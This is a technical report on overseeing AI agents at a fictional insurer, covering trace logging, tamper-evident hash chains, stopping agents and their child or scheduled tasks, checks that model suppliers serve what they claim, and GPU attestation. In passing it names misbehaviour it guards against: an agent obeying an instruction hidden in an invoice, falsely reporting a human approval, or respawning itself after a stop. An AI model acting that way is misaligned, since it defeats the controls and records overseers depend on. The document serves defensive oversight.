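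The tree has a gap wherever a supplier drops the identifier. Fennick should therefore also store the supplier's own number for each request, so that it can ask about that request later. Some suppliers now export traces themselves. Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for its Claude Platform in October 2026, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export of whole agent sessions. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* explains how customers can have audit data sent to their own server and decide how long to keep it. Buyers should check that such features are switched on, since tracing in the programming tool Claude Code, for example, is off by default.

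### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

Most of these exports use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for collecting logs, measurements and traces. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the tokens used and the tool called. These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, with the status "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August.

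Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field name "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default, so two of Fennick's agents could follow the conventions and still use different names for the same field. Fennick should translate both names into its own fixed format and keep the original entries.

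Suppliers can also use the same name for different quantities. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, Holloran (2026) advises developers to normalise token counts before comparing costs. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, of which the supplier reads 8,000 from a cache at a lower price. One supplier might report 10,000 input tokens, while another reports 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 cached tokens. A dashboard that reads only the input token count would show a fivefold difference for the same work.

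Agents that don't yet produce such traces need extra code. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding this code takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and it needs maintenance as the framework changes. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

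### Hash chains and outside copies

An attacker, or an employee who made an expensive mistake, may want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two different records with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the current record and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of record n = H(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

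Suppose an administrator changes the amount in record 500 from €24,000 to €2,400. The record no longer matches its stored fingerprint. If the administrator replaces that fingerprint, record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate all the later fingerprints, which makes the chain consistent again. Fennick can limit this by sending the latest fingerprint every ten minutes to an outside party, such as its auditor. The administrator can then rewrite or delete records without the auditor noticing only if they were added after the last fingerprint was sent.

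This proves that nobody has altered a record since the outside party received the fingerprint, but not that the record was true or that the log is complete. If the gateway wrote "approved by Ines" because the agent falsely said she had approved, the chain preserves the false entry. If an old script sends a payment straight to the bank, the log has no entry for it and the chain shows no break.

Tallam reports that, in tests of the architecture's decision-making component, investigators could reconstruct the evidence in every trial and the tamper protection worked as designed. Those tests could not cover actions that never reached the component.

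OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. Every service can be running while one connection between them silently loses data. Fennick can have each agent's sandbox send a short signal every minute, with a missing signal triggering an alert. It can also compare its log with records that other companies keep. A payment on the bank statement with no matching log entry means that someone has bypassed the gateway, and a bill from model B's supplier for more tokens than Fennick logged could mean the same.

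### Secrets and customers' data in the log

Suppose Fennick's agents make 48,000 model calls a day, and an average prompt and answer take up 40 kilobytes. Storing the full text would take 1.9 gigabytes a day, or about 350 gigabytes in six months. Storing only the details in the table above, at 2 kilobytes a call, would take about 18 gigabytes in six months. Fennick can afford either, but storing the full text would give everyone with access to the log a second copy of customers' letters and medical reports.

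Logs can also contain secrets that nobody meant to record. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in the command line. The monitoring software copied the whole command line into every span, so the password reached the bank's monitoring supplier. Kröhling, whose company sells tools for finding such data, has also found access tokens in web addresses and tax numbers in measurements.

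Holloran recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default. But without the prompt text, Fennick might not be able to tell that an agent had followed an instruction hidden in an invoice. A compromise is to keep the text in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and put only a fingerprint of the text in the log. Fennick can then delete the text after, say, 30 days without breaking the hash chain. A fingerprint of something short, such as a phone number, gives little protection, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and compare them. Fennick should therefore add a long random value to the text before fingerprinting it, and later delete both together.

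### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that prices Fennick's life policies would probably be high-risk, while the motor claims agent probably would not.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| **Article 12:** the system can automatically record events over its lifetime | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it |
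| **Article 19:** keep these logs for at least six months | The provider, for logs under its control |
| **Article 26:** keep these logs for at least six months | The deployer, which uses the system, for logs under its control |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works, but it does not require hash chains or a particular format. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* give the retention rules, which other laws, especially those on personal data, can change. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. If Fennick built the pricing agent itself, it would have both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

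None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the EU has postponed them. The amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. If Fennick starts using a system before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make systems intended for their use comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

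Technical standards for these logs are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fennick therefore needs a way to suspend the pricing agent and any work it has handed to others.

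### Six ways to stop an agent or a job

"Stopping" an agent can mean several things, and each leaves some activity running.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse new work** | New tasks | Tasks already under way and all their later steps |
| **Revoke credentials** | New tokens, and calls that the receiver checks against the revocation | Calls with unexpired tokens where the receiver checks only the date; local computing |
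| **Pause** | The agent's next step, with its memory intact | Requests already sent; child agents; chips and records that the agent has reserved |
| **Checkpoint and evict** | The job, after it saves its progress, which frees its chips | Work that the job started on other machines |
| **Cut the network** | All new messages to and from the machine | Local computing; requests that have already arrived elsewhere |
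| **Power off** | Everything on the machine | Everything on other machines |

Harsher measures also have drawbacks. Cutting the network may also cut off the operator's commands and the agent's logs. Powering off a machine erases its memory, including unsaved work and evidence that investigators may need after an attack. Eviction gives a job time to save its work, as at Alibaba, but a compromised job could use that time to do more damage.

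None of the six cancels a request that a supplier has already accepted. If the claims agent has sent model B's supplier a batch of 500 letters to summarise, the supplier will continue the work and charge for it even if Fennick switches off the agent's machine. Fennick has to send a separate cancellation, which requires the supplier's number for the batch. Some suppliers may not allow cancellation.

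Scheduled tasks can outlast an agent in the same way. The agent may have told a bank to make a payment on Friday, or set a timer to start a new copy of itself at midnight. The Kubernetes reconciliation loop can also restart an agent that an operator has killed, unless the operator first sets the desired number of copies to zero.

Child agents, which are started by other agents, need their own stop commands. Fennick should first prevent the parent from starting more children, because it might otherwise replace those that are stopped, and then use the trace to find the existing ones. A child on a supplier's servers stops only if the supplier cooperates, but Fennick can refuse the child's requests at the gateway.

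### How long a stop takes

Suppose an agent on Fennick's machines starts sending two harmful requests a second to the parts supplier. Monitoring takes 30 seconds to detect them, and the order to revoke the agent's access takes another 5 seconds to reach the authorization server. But the agent may have received a new token just before the order arrived. The supplier checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting Fennick, so it accepts the token for its full lifetime of 300 seconds.

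longest stop time = 30 + 5 + 300 = 335 seconds

335 seconds × 2 actions a second = 670 actions

Fennick could use shorter-lived tokens or have the supplier ask the authorization server about every request. If 200 copies of agents are running, each with one token and up to two actions a second, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Longest stop time | Harmful actions | Load on the authorization server |
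|---|---|---|---|
| **300-second tokens** | 335 seconds | 670 | 0.7 renewals a second |
| **60-second tokens** | 95 seconds | 190 | 3.3 renewals a second |
| **10-second tokens** | 45 seconds | 90 | 20 renewals a second |
| **Check on every request** | 35 seconds | 70 | Up to 400 checks a second |

Each check also adds a delay. If a check takes 10 milliseconds, a task with 50 requests in a row takes half a second longer. The effect on availability may matter more. Suppose the supplier's service and the authorization server each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Requests that need both succeed about 99.8% of the time, so the expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. Many agents with 300-second tokens could continue through an authorization server outage of a minute or two, while agents with 10-second tokens would all stop within 10 seconds.

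Fennick could check every payment and use longer-lived tokens for reading repair prices. When all requests pass through Fennick's own gateway, the gateway can apply the revocation itself, and stopping an agent takes 35 seconds regardless of the token's lifetime. Detection takes 30 of those seconds, so faster monitoring would help Fennick more than faster revocation. A rate limit helps even before anyone detects a problem, because an agent limited to one payment a minute could make at most six in 335 seconds.

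Delegation can make the stop take longer. Suppose a child agent exchanges its token at the supplier's authorization server, which has not received the revocation, in the last second before the token expires. If the new token also lasts 300 seconds, the stop takes almost 635 seconds. In Tallam's design, an agent's authority includes only permissions that are unexpired along the whole chain of delegation. Fennick can get a similar result by requiring every exchanged token to expire no later than the original.

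Revoking an agent's token does not stop the agent if it can request another. The claims agent can do so with its certificate, which lasts an hour, so the authorization server also has to block the agent's identity.

### Half-finished work and safe states

A fast stop can itself do harm. Suppose the claims agent settles a claim in four steps, each of which has a compensating action that reverses or repairs it:

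| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| **1. Reserve €2,400 for the repair** | Release the money |
| **2. Pay the garage** | Ask the garage to return the payment |
| **3. Mark the claim as settled** | Reopen the claim |
| **4. Write to the customer** | Send a correction |

If Fennick stops the agent between steps 2 and 3, the garage has its money but the claim still looks unpaid, so an employee or another agent may pay it again. A safe state is one in which work can stop without causing further harm. This task has two safe states, one before the agent reserves any money and one after the customer's letter has gone out.

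When the agent stops anywhere else, a separate program should bring the claim to one of these states. If the payment was correct, the program marks the claim as settled and sends a standard letter. If the payment was wrong, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. The program should follow fixed instructions, because Fennick has just decided not to trust the agent. It also needs its own identity and permissions, or the revocation that stopped the agent would stop the repair too. Since the program might crash halfway, it has to check which actions have already happened before repeating any.

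Compensation does not always restore the earlier situation. The garage may refuse to return the money, and the customer may already have relied on the letter. Agents should therefore take steps that are hard to reverse as late as possible. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, the program has to wait for the bank's answer before deciding whether to continue or compensate for earlier steps.

For some tasks, doing nothing is unsafe. If one of Fennick's agents sends tow trucks to drivers who have broken down, stopping it could leave people waiting beside a motorway. Its safe state has to include a handover to employees, who take new calls and get a list of the drivers still waiting.

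Fennick can rehearse all this on a copy of the claims system with a mock bank. Staff would stop the agent after each of the four steps, and once in the middle of a payment, then check whether the records agree and how long the repair took. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever the steps change. For the towing agent, the rehearsal has to involve the people who would take over, preferably at night, when the fewest of them are on duty.

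## Verifying what outside suppliers actually run

Fennick can rehearse a stop on its own systems, but its records about models B and C depend on what the suppliers report. If the log lists model B as the author of a repair estimate, Fennick's only evidence is the supplier's report.

A supplier can save money by answering with a smaller or older model, or with a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits. It might do this for every request or only at busy times. It could also add its own instructions to the prompt, or run the model in a country that the contract forbids. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a supplier may have a harmless reason for switching models, such as balancing load, but an undisclosed switch still makes the customer's service less reliable.

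Suppose anyone can download model B's weights, but model C's supplier keeps C's weights secret. Fennick can then check B in several ways that won't work for C.

### How many prompts an accuracy test needs

The obvious check is to count correct answers. Suppose the genuine model B gets 80% of Fennick's questions right and a quantised copy gets 75%. Fennick compares one group of answers from the supplier with another from a copy it trusts. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call the test's power. Each group then needs

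n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For 80% and 75%, n is about 1,090, which costs $33 at $0.03 a call. If the supplier uses the quantised copy for only a tenth of requests, accuracy falls to 79.5%. The difference is ten times smaller, so the test needs almost 100 times as many prompts, or about 100,000 per group, at a cost of $3,000.

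The real difference may be even smaller. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, while an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Fennick should use its own settled claims as test questions and mix them with ordinary requests.

### Statistical tests of the text

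A test can get more information from each answer by comparing the words instead of marking the answer right or wrong. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the supplier and one from a trusted copy. For each pair of answers, they count the positions where both have the same token. If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers within a set. With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark.

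In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a host serves a model) for four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

This test works poorly when a supplier substitutes only some answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy of the model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest supplier. The text classifiers they trained to distinguish quantised models from the originals did no better than guessing.

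Honest hosts differ too, because they choose their own default prompts and their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate such differences from substitution in four steps:

1. Send 200 different prompts and collect the answers.
2. Run the claimed model locally and calculate how improbable each answer is under that model.
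3. Find the temperature at which the answers as a whole look typical. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, which shift all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that are still far too improbable, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to be running the advertised model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so Fennick could audit model B every day. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test almost never detected it, even with 400 requests.

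Verifying model C requires a method that works without the weights. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Models tend to repeat their own unusual choices, so their answers can identify them. Forty answers identified the correct model among 94 in 92.5% of cases. Fennick could build a profile of model C from the developer's own service and compare a reseller's answers with that profile.

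In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The audit cost $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, another matched the claimed model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved. The method finds the nearest known model, so a host serving a quantised copy can still pass.

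Parikh also found in the bills that a one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7, which suggests that someone had added a long text before the question. Fennick already logs token counts, so it can detect when such an addition appears or changes, but it would miss unbilled additions. The audit may have included some of these, since five models could state the current date although their bills covered only the question.

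Unofficial resellers appear to be much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell well-known models without documenting where they get them. Eleven failed the identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, partly with 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a preference the user had changed midway. It found silent substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from the published prices.

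These results do not show whether hosts have become more honest since 2024, because Gao and colleagues' test can detect quantisation, Parikh's mainly detects when a different model has been substituted, and the resellers are a separate market.

### When an honest host fails

A host can fail a test because of wrong settings rather than fraud. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about other companies' hosting and found that many came from wrong settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for hosts, five of which the company has made open source. The first tests whether a host enforces the right settings, and a later one uses long mathematical answers to expose faults that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

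vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells of an engineer who ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights and at first got broken tool calls, while Moonshot's own service made 1,286 without a format error. Accidental faults at a model's developer, like Anthropic's in 2025, can also look like substitution. If model B fails a test, Fennick should stop using it for important claims, send the supplier the failed requests and ask for an explanation. It should also repeat the tests regularly, since *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the quality of hosts changes over time.

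No test of a model's output can show where the supplier ran it, and response times help only a little. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in 70 milliseconds a signal could travel 7,000 kilometres and back, which is more than enough to get from Frankfurt to New York and return.

### Fingerprints of intermediate computations

Output tests judge a batch of answers. If the supplier cooperates, Fennick can check single answers instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which depend on the weights, the prompt and the numerical precision. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn them into a small fingerprint:

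1. Once every 32 tokens, the supplier picks the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Rounding differences between GPUs affect large values least.
2. It encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. Fennick feeds the prompt and the answer into its own copy of model B. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.
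4. Fennick compares its activations with the fingerprint and accepts small differences.

The main limit allows at most 38 of the 128 values to differ in rough size. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different GPUs or software, at most 28 differed. At least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 when they used another model. They set the limit after studying such differences, which partly explains why their tests had no mistakes, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The gap is much narrower for 8-bit copies of a model, which they could not always distinguish reliably from the original.

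*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) detects smaller changes. In one method, the supplier and the customer agree on the random seed, which determines every random choice the model makes while writing. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and the verifier measures how far off the others are. This method identified 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A second method compresses the activations in a different way and needed only two tokens.

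Activation fingerprints show that the claimed model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. A supplier could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the claimed model over the finished text to produce the fingerprint. With a shared seed, the verifier would detect this because the claimed model would have produced different words.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that verifiers can require results to match exactly. In his experiments, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (how many requests the GPU handles together) stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines for quantised models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A supplier that reported these details could not blame a mismatch on rounding.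 Most of these details rarely change, and the batch size adds one number to the log for each step. Suppliers may still refuse to report them, since the details reveal how they run their business.

Checking individual answers helps most when substitution is rare. If the supplier substitutes a share s of its answers and a check always detects a substituted answer, checking n answers at random finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

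| Share of answers affected | Accuracy test: prompts per group | Fingerprints: checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 1,090 | 1 |
| **Half** | 4,200 | 5 |
| **A tenth** | About 100,000 | 29 |
| **One in 100** | About 10 million | 299 |

The supplier has to send a fingerprint with every answer, before it knows which answers Fennick will check. Fennick also needs the model's weights to do the check, and it doesn't have them for model C. An auditor could check model C if its supplier trusted that auditor with a copy of the weights.

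### Attestation of a confidential GPU

With all the methods described so far, the supplier can still read every prompt. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware to isolate or encrypt a program and its data, so that the machine's operators cannot read or change them. Attestation is signed evidence that this protection is active and that specific software has been loaded.

Suppose Fennick wants to run model A on rented Y chips without showing the weights or customers' files to the cloud provider:

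1. **Measure the start-up.** The processor starts a virtual machine in a protected area. Before each important piece of software runs, the system records its hash. The GPU records the hashes of its own internal software.
2. **Sign a report.** Fennick sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The processor and the GPU return their hashes with this number and sign them with keys that trace back to the manufacturers.
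3. **Check against reference values.** Fennick checks the signatures, makes sure that the protected mode is on, and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions. The report must also contain the public key of the virtual machine. Otherwise the provider could show a report from a protected machine and send Fennick's data to another.
4. **Release the keys.** If everything matches, Fennick's key service encrypts the key to model A's weights so that only this virtual machine can read it. If anything differs, the service sends no key and the model cannot start.

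Because of the last step, a failed attestation stops the data from being sent. A report read the next day would reveal the problem only after the data had left.

Attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. If an approved program copies prompts into a log outside the protected area, its attestation report will still match. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to check the hashes of models. Attestation could also work for model C, because a hash does not reveal the weights. Fennick could confirm that C's supplier was using the same version as the day before, but could not find out how the supplier had trained it.

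The slowdown is small. In Cai and colleagues' test with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100, protection reduced throughput by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports almost normal speed on newer chips after changes to software and settings.

### Supported chips and mixed fleets

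Nvidia GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) described Nvidia's protection as the only kind for accelerators that was coming into large-scale use. The GPU must be paired with a CPU that has its own protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Google Cloud offers H100 GPUs with Intel TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

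Protection depends on the chip's generation as well as its maker. The H100 does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so a model that spans several H100s has to send its data through the CPU. Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts both. For any other accelerator, Fennick should ask the maker for a sample report and the reference values, and treat the chip as unprotected until Fennick can check them itself.

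A job that runs on several machines is only as well protected as the least protected of them. Suppose 60 of Fennick's 100 Y chips are in machines with a protected processor. The inventory has to record which ones, and the scheduler must keep customers' files off the other 40, even during failover or when the 60 are full. If a protected machine processed the prompt and an unprotected one generated the answer, the key-value cache would carry the customer's data out of the protected area.

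Updating a driver changes its hash, so the key service will refuse healthy machines until somebody approves the new version. Fennick should test and approve each version before the cloud provider installs it, and keep the previous version on the approved list until the update is complete.

### Physical access to the machine

Researchers have published attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server. The attacker generally connects equipment between the processor and its memory and uses the traffic to learn about protected data. In some cases, researchers recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key could sign a report that passes verification for a machine with no protection.

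Attestation is better at ruling out tampering by a remote administrator, or by another customer on the same machine, than by a technician who can open the server. If model B's supplier owns its data centre, Fennick still has to trust the supplier's staff. If the supplier rents machines from a large cloud company, the supplier's employees normally have no physical access to them, and a physical attack would need help from someone at the cloud company. Fennick should ask who can enter the server hall, whether they work in pairs, and who reviews the camera recordings.

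The report identifies a chip but not its location. An auditor could visit the supplier's hall in Frankfurt and record the identities of the chips there. Later reports from those chips would be good evidence that the work took place in Frankfurt, as long as nobody had moved the chips or stolen their keys.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof requires no trust in the chip maker or the technicians. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each answer that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. If this is a zero-knowledge proof, Fennick learns nothing else about the weights, so the method suits model C. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so several machines can work in parallel. The verifier also checks that the commitment belongs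 to the announced model.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking one, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the main obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (November 2026) needs about 23 milliseconds to prove each token, which is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If Fennick sent model B 10,000 requests a day with 10,000 tokens each, proofs at that speed would keep 27 GPUs busy around the clock.

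The models in these tests are also fairly small. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM results for 13 billion parameters, while hosts sell models with hundreds of billions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves training steps instead of answers, also reached 13 billion. Proving took 16 seconds for its smallest model and 131 for its largest, with 512 tokens each, and the time grew more slowly than model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

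*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that needs less computation. The supplier takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The customer can check these in 12 milliseconds. One path covers only a small part of the computation, and the supplier has to reveal the weights along it, which C's supplier might refuse to do.

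For now, Fennick could ask for full proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, if the supplier commits to every answer first. Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation, so it would not show where the supplier ran it or whether the supplier kept a copy of the prompt.

### Audit rights in the contract

Fennick has to cover what it cannot verify technically in its contracts. For model B, it should ask for:

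- the exact model version and precision, with notice before either changes
- a list of the countries and subcontractors that may process its requests
- records of the version, region and machine for each request, kept for at least six months
- visits by an independent auditor, who may choose requests at random and have the supplier run them again
- a refund and the right to leave if the supplier breaks these terms

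An auditor can also check how the supplier deletes data and who can access it. But an audit covers a limited period, and the supplier controls much of the evidence. A supplier could prepare its systems for an announced visit and change them afterwards. Fennick should compare the supplier's records with its own gateway log, which the supplier cannot change.

Contracts and technical checks support each other, because a supplier loses little by substituting answers unless it is likely to be caught and then penalized. Suppose the supplier of model B could save $0.02 on each substituted answer. Substituting a tenth of 300,000 monthly answers would save it $600 a month. If Fennick makes 29 reliable fingerprint checks a month, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, so a penalty of more than about $630 would remove the expected profit.

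Small customers may not get these terms. A large supplier might offer Fennick only a standard auditor's report that covers its general security but not which model answers which request. Fennick could join other insurers to pay for a shared audit, or choose a smaller supplier that accepts one. It should also check that there is a company behind the contract, because a right to audit would be of little use if the supplier could not be identified or had closed. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services they examined, and that four of the 17 had already closed.

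## Protecting the plane from failure and takeover

Fennick's checks on suppliers all run through its own control plane. If the plane fails, all 40 agents may stop even though every chip and model still works. An attacker who takes it over gets the keys for models B and C, access to the payment system, and the power to rewrite the rules. The plane is both a single point of failure and a valuable target because it connects to everything and holds all the credentials.

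### Four outages that began in control software

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's API server, and most of the large clusters lost their control planes. The programs that answered users could have kept running, but they used DNS to look up one another's network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. Engineers identified the cause within minutes but could not remove the service because the overloaded API servers no longer accepted their commands. They shrank the clusters, blocked other administrative requests and added API servers until they regained access. The outage lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes and affected every OpenAI product.

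Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began when a policy with blank fields reached Service Control, the program that approves each request to its cloud. The policy triggered new quota-checking code, which Google had installed region by region but no earlier policy had used. Google copies such policies to all regions within seconds, so Service Control crashed everywhere. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In one large region, however, the restarting programs all read the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was also down, and customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

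In October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lost the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to two copies of a program that updates DNS records. One copy checked that its plan was current, but was then delayed for a long time. By the time it applied the plan, the other copy had applied a much newer one. The old plan replaced the new one, and a clean-up step then deleted the old plan, leaving no address. Engineers restored the records by hand in just over two and a half hours. A gateway that checks a claim's version and pays a moment later has the same weakness, because the version can change in between.

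Servers already running in the affected region, Northern Virginia, stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. The system that manages the physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it finished them, and AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

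Cloudflare, which carries Internet traffic for other companies, had written a clean-up task to replace a risky manual step. On 20 February 2026, the task requested the customer address blocks due for deletion but left a value blank, and the interface returned every block. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Some customers could restore their own addresses, but the task had also deleted the settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although the published timeline covers an hour less.

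None of the four involved an attack. Three began with a routine change and one with unlucky timing. In each case, the control software then spread the fault as efficiently as it spreads correct instructions. Two failures of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, in October 2025 show how much the type of fault can affect how far an outage spreads. Dubie reports that software defects on 9 October affected users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, while a configuration change on 29 October affected users worldwide. The second failure lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025).

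### Running on the last good settings

The data plane should keep working on its last good settings when the control plane is unavailable. Engineers call this static stability. Kong's *Partial Outage on Konnect Control Plane* (2026) describes a February 2026 failure in part of the control plane for its gateway product. New settings stopped reaching the gateways, but existing traffic continued. Fennick can get the same result if every copy of its gateway stores the current rules, the list of permitted models and the addresses it needs.

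Hidden dependencies can make this design fail. At OpenAI, the dependency was DNS. At AWS, credentials on machines in a data-analysis service expired during the outage. Automated software tried to replace the machines but couldn't, because no new servers could start. Some of the service's customers had to wait until 28 hours after the outage began for it to recover.

Fennick's agents have certificates that last an hour. If the agents renew their certificates every 30 minutes, they can keep working for at least 30 minutes without the server that issues them. Four-hour certificates with hourly renewal would give them at least three hours. As with tokens, the longer lifetime is better suited to agents that only look up prices than to agents that can pay.

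Old settings also become less suitable as conditions change. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with its control plane but kept carrying traffic normally at first. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, a change in the network's layout then sent too much traffic over a few links, and customers' data was delayed or lost.

### Staged changes and cells

A cell is a separate copy of a service that handles only some of its users. Fennick could divide its agents into four cells of ten, each with its own gateway and copy of the rules, and make every change in one cell first. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that the company now releases most configuration changes in stages, and that software automatically reverses a change if network health measurements get worse. One Cloudflare service runs a separate copy for free customers, which receives changes before the copies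 for paying customers do.

The wait between stages must be longer than a fault takes to appear. OpenAI's machines cached old DNS records for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the new service spread to every cluster. If Fennick changed one cell every five minutes, all four would have a similar fault after 15 minutes, before anyone noticed a problem. With 30 minutes between stages, the fault would reach only ten agents, but a harmless change would take 90 minutes to reach the last cell.

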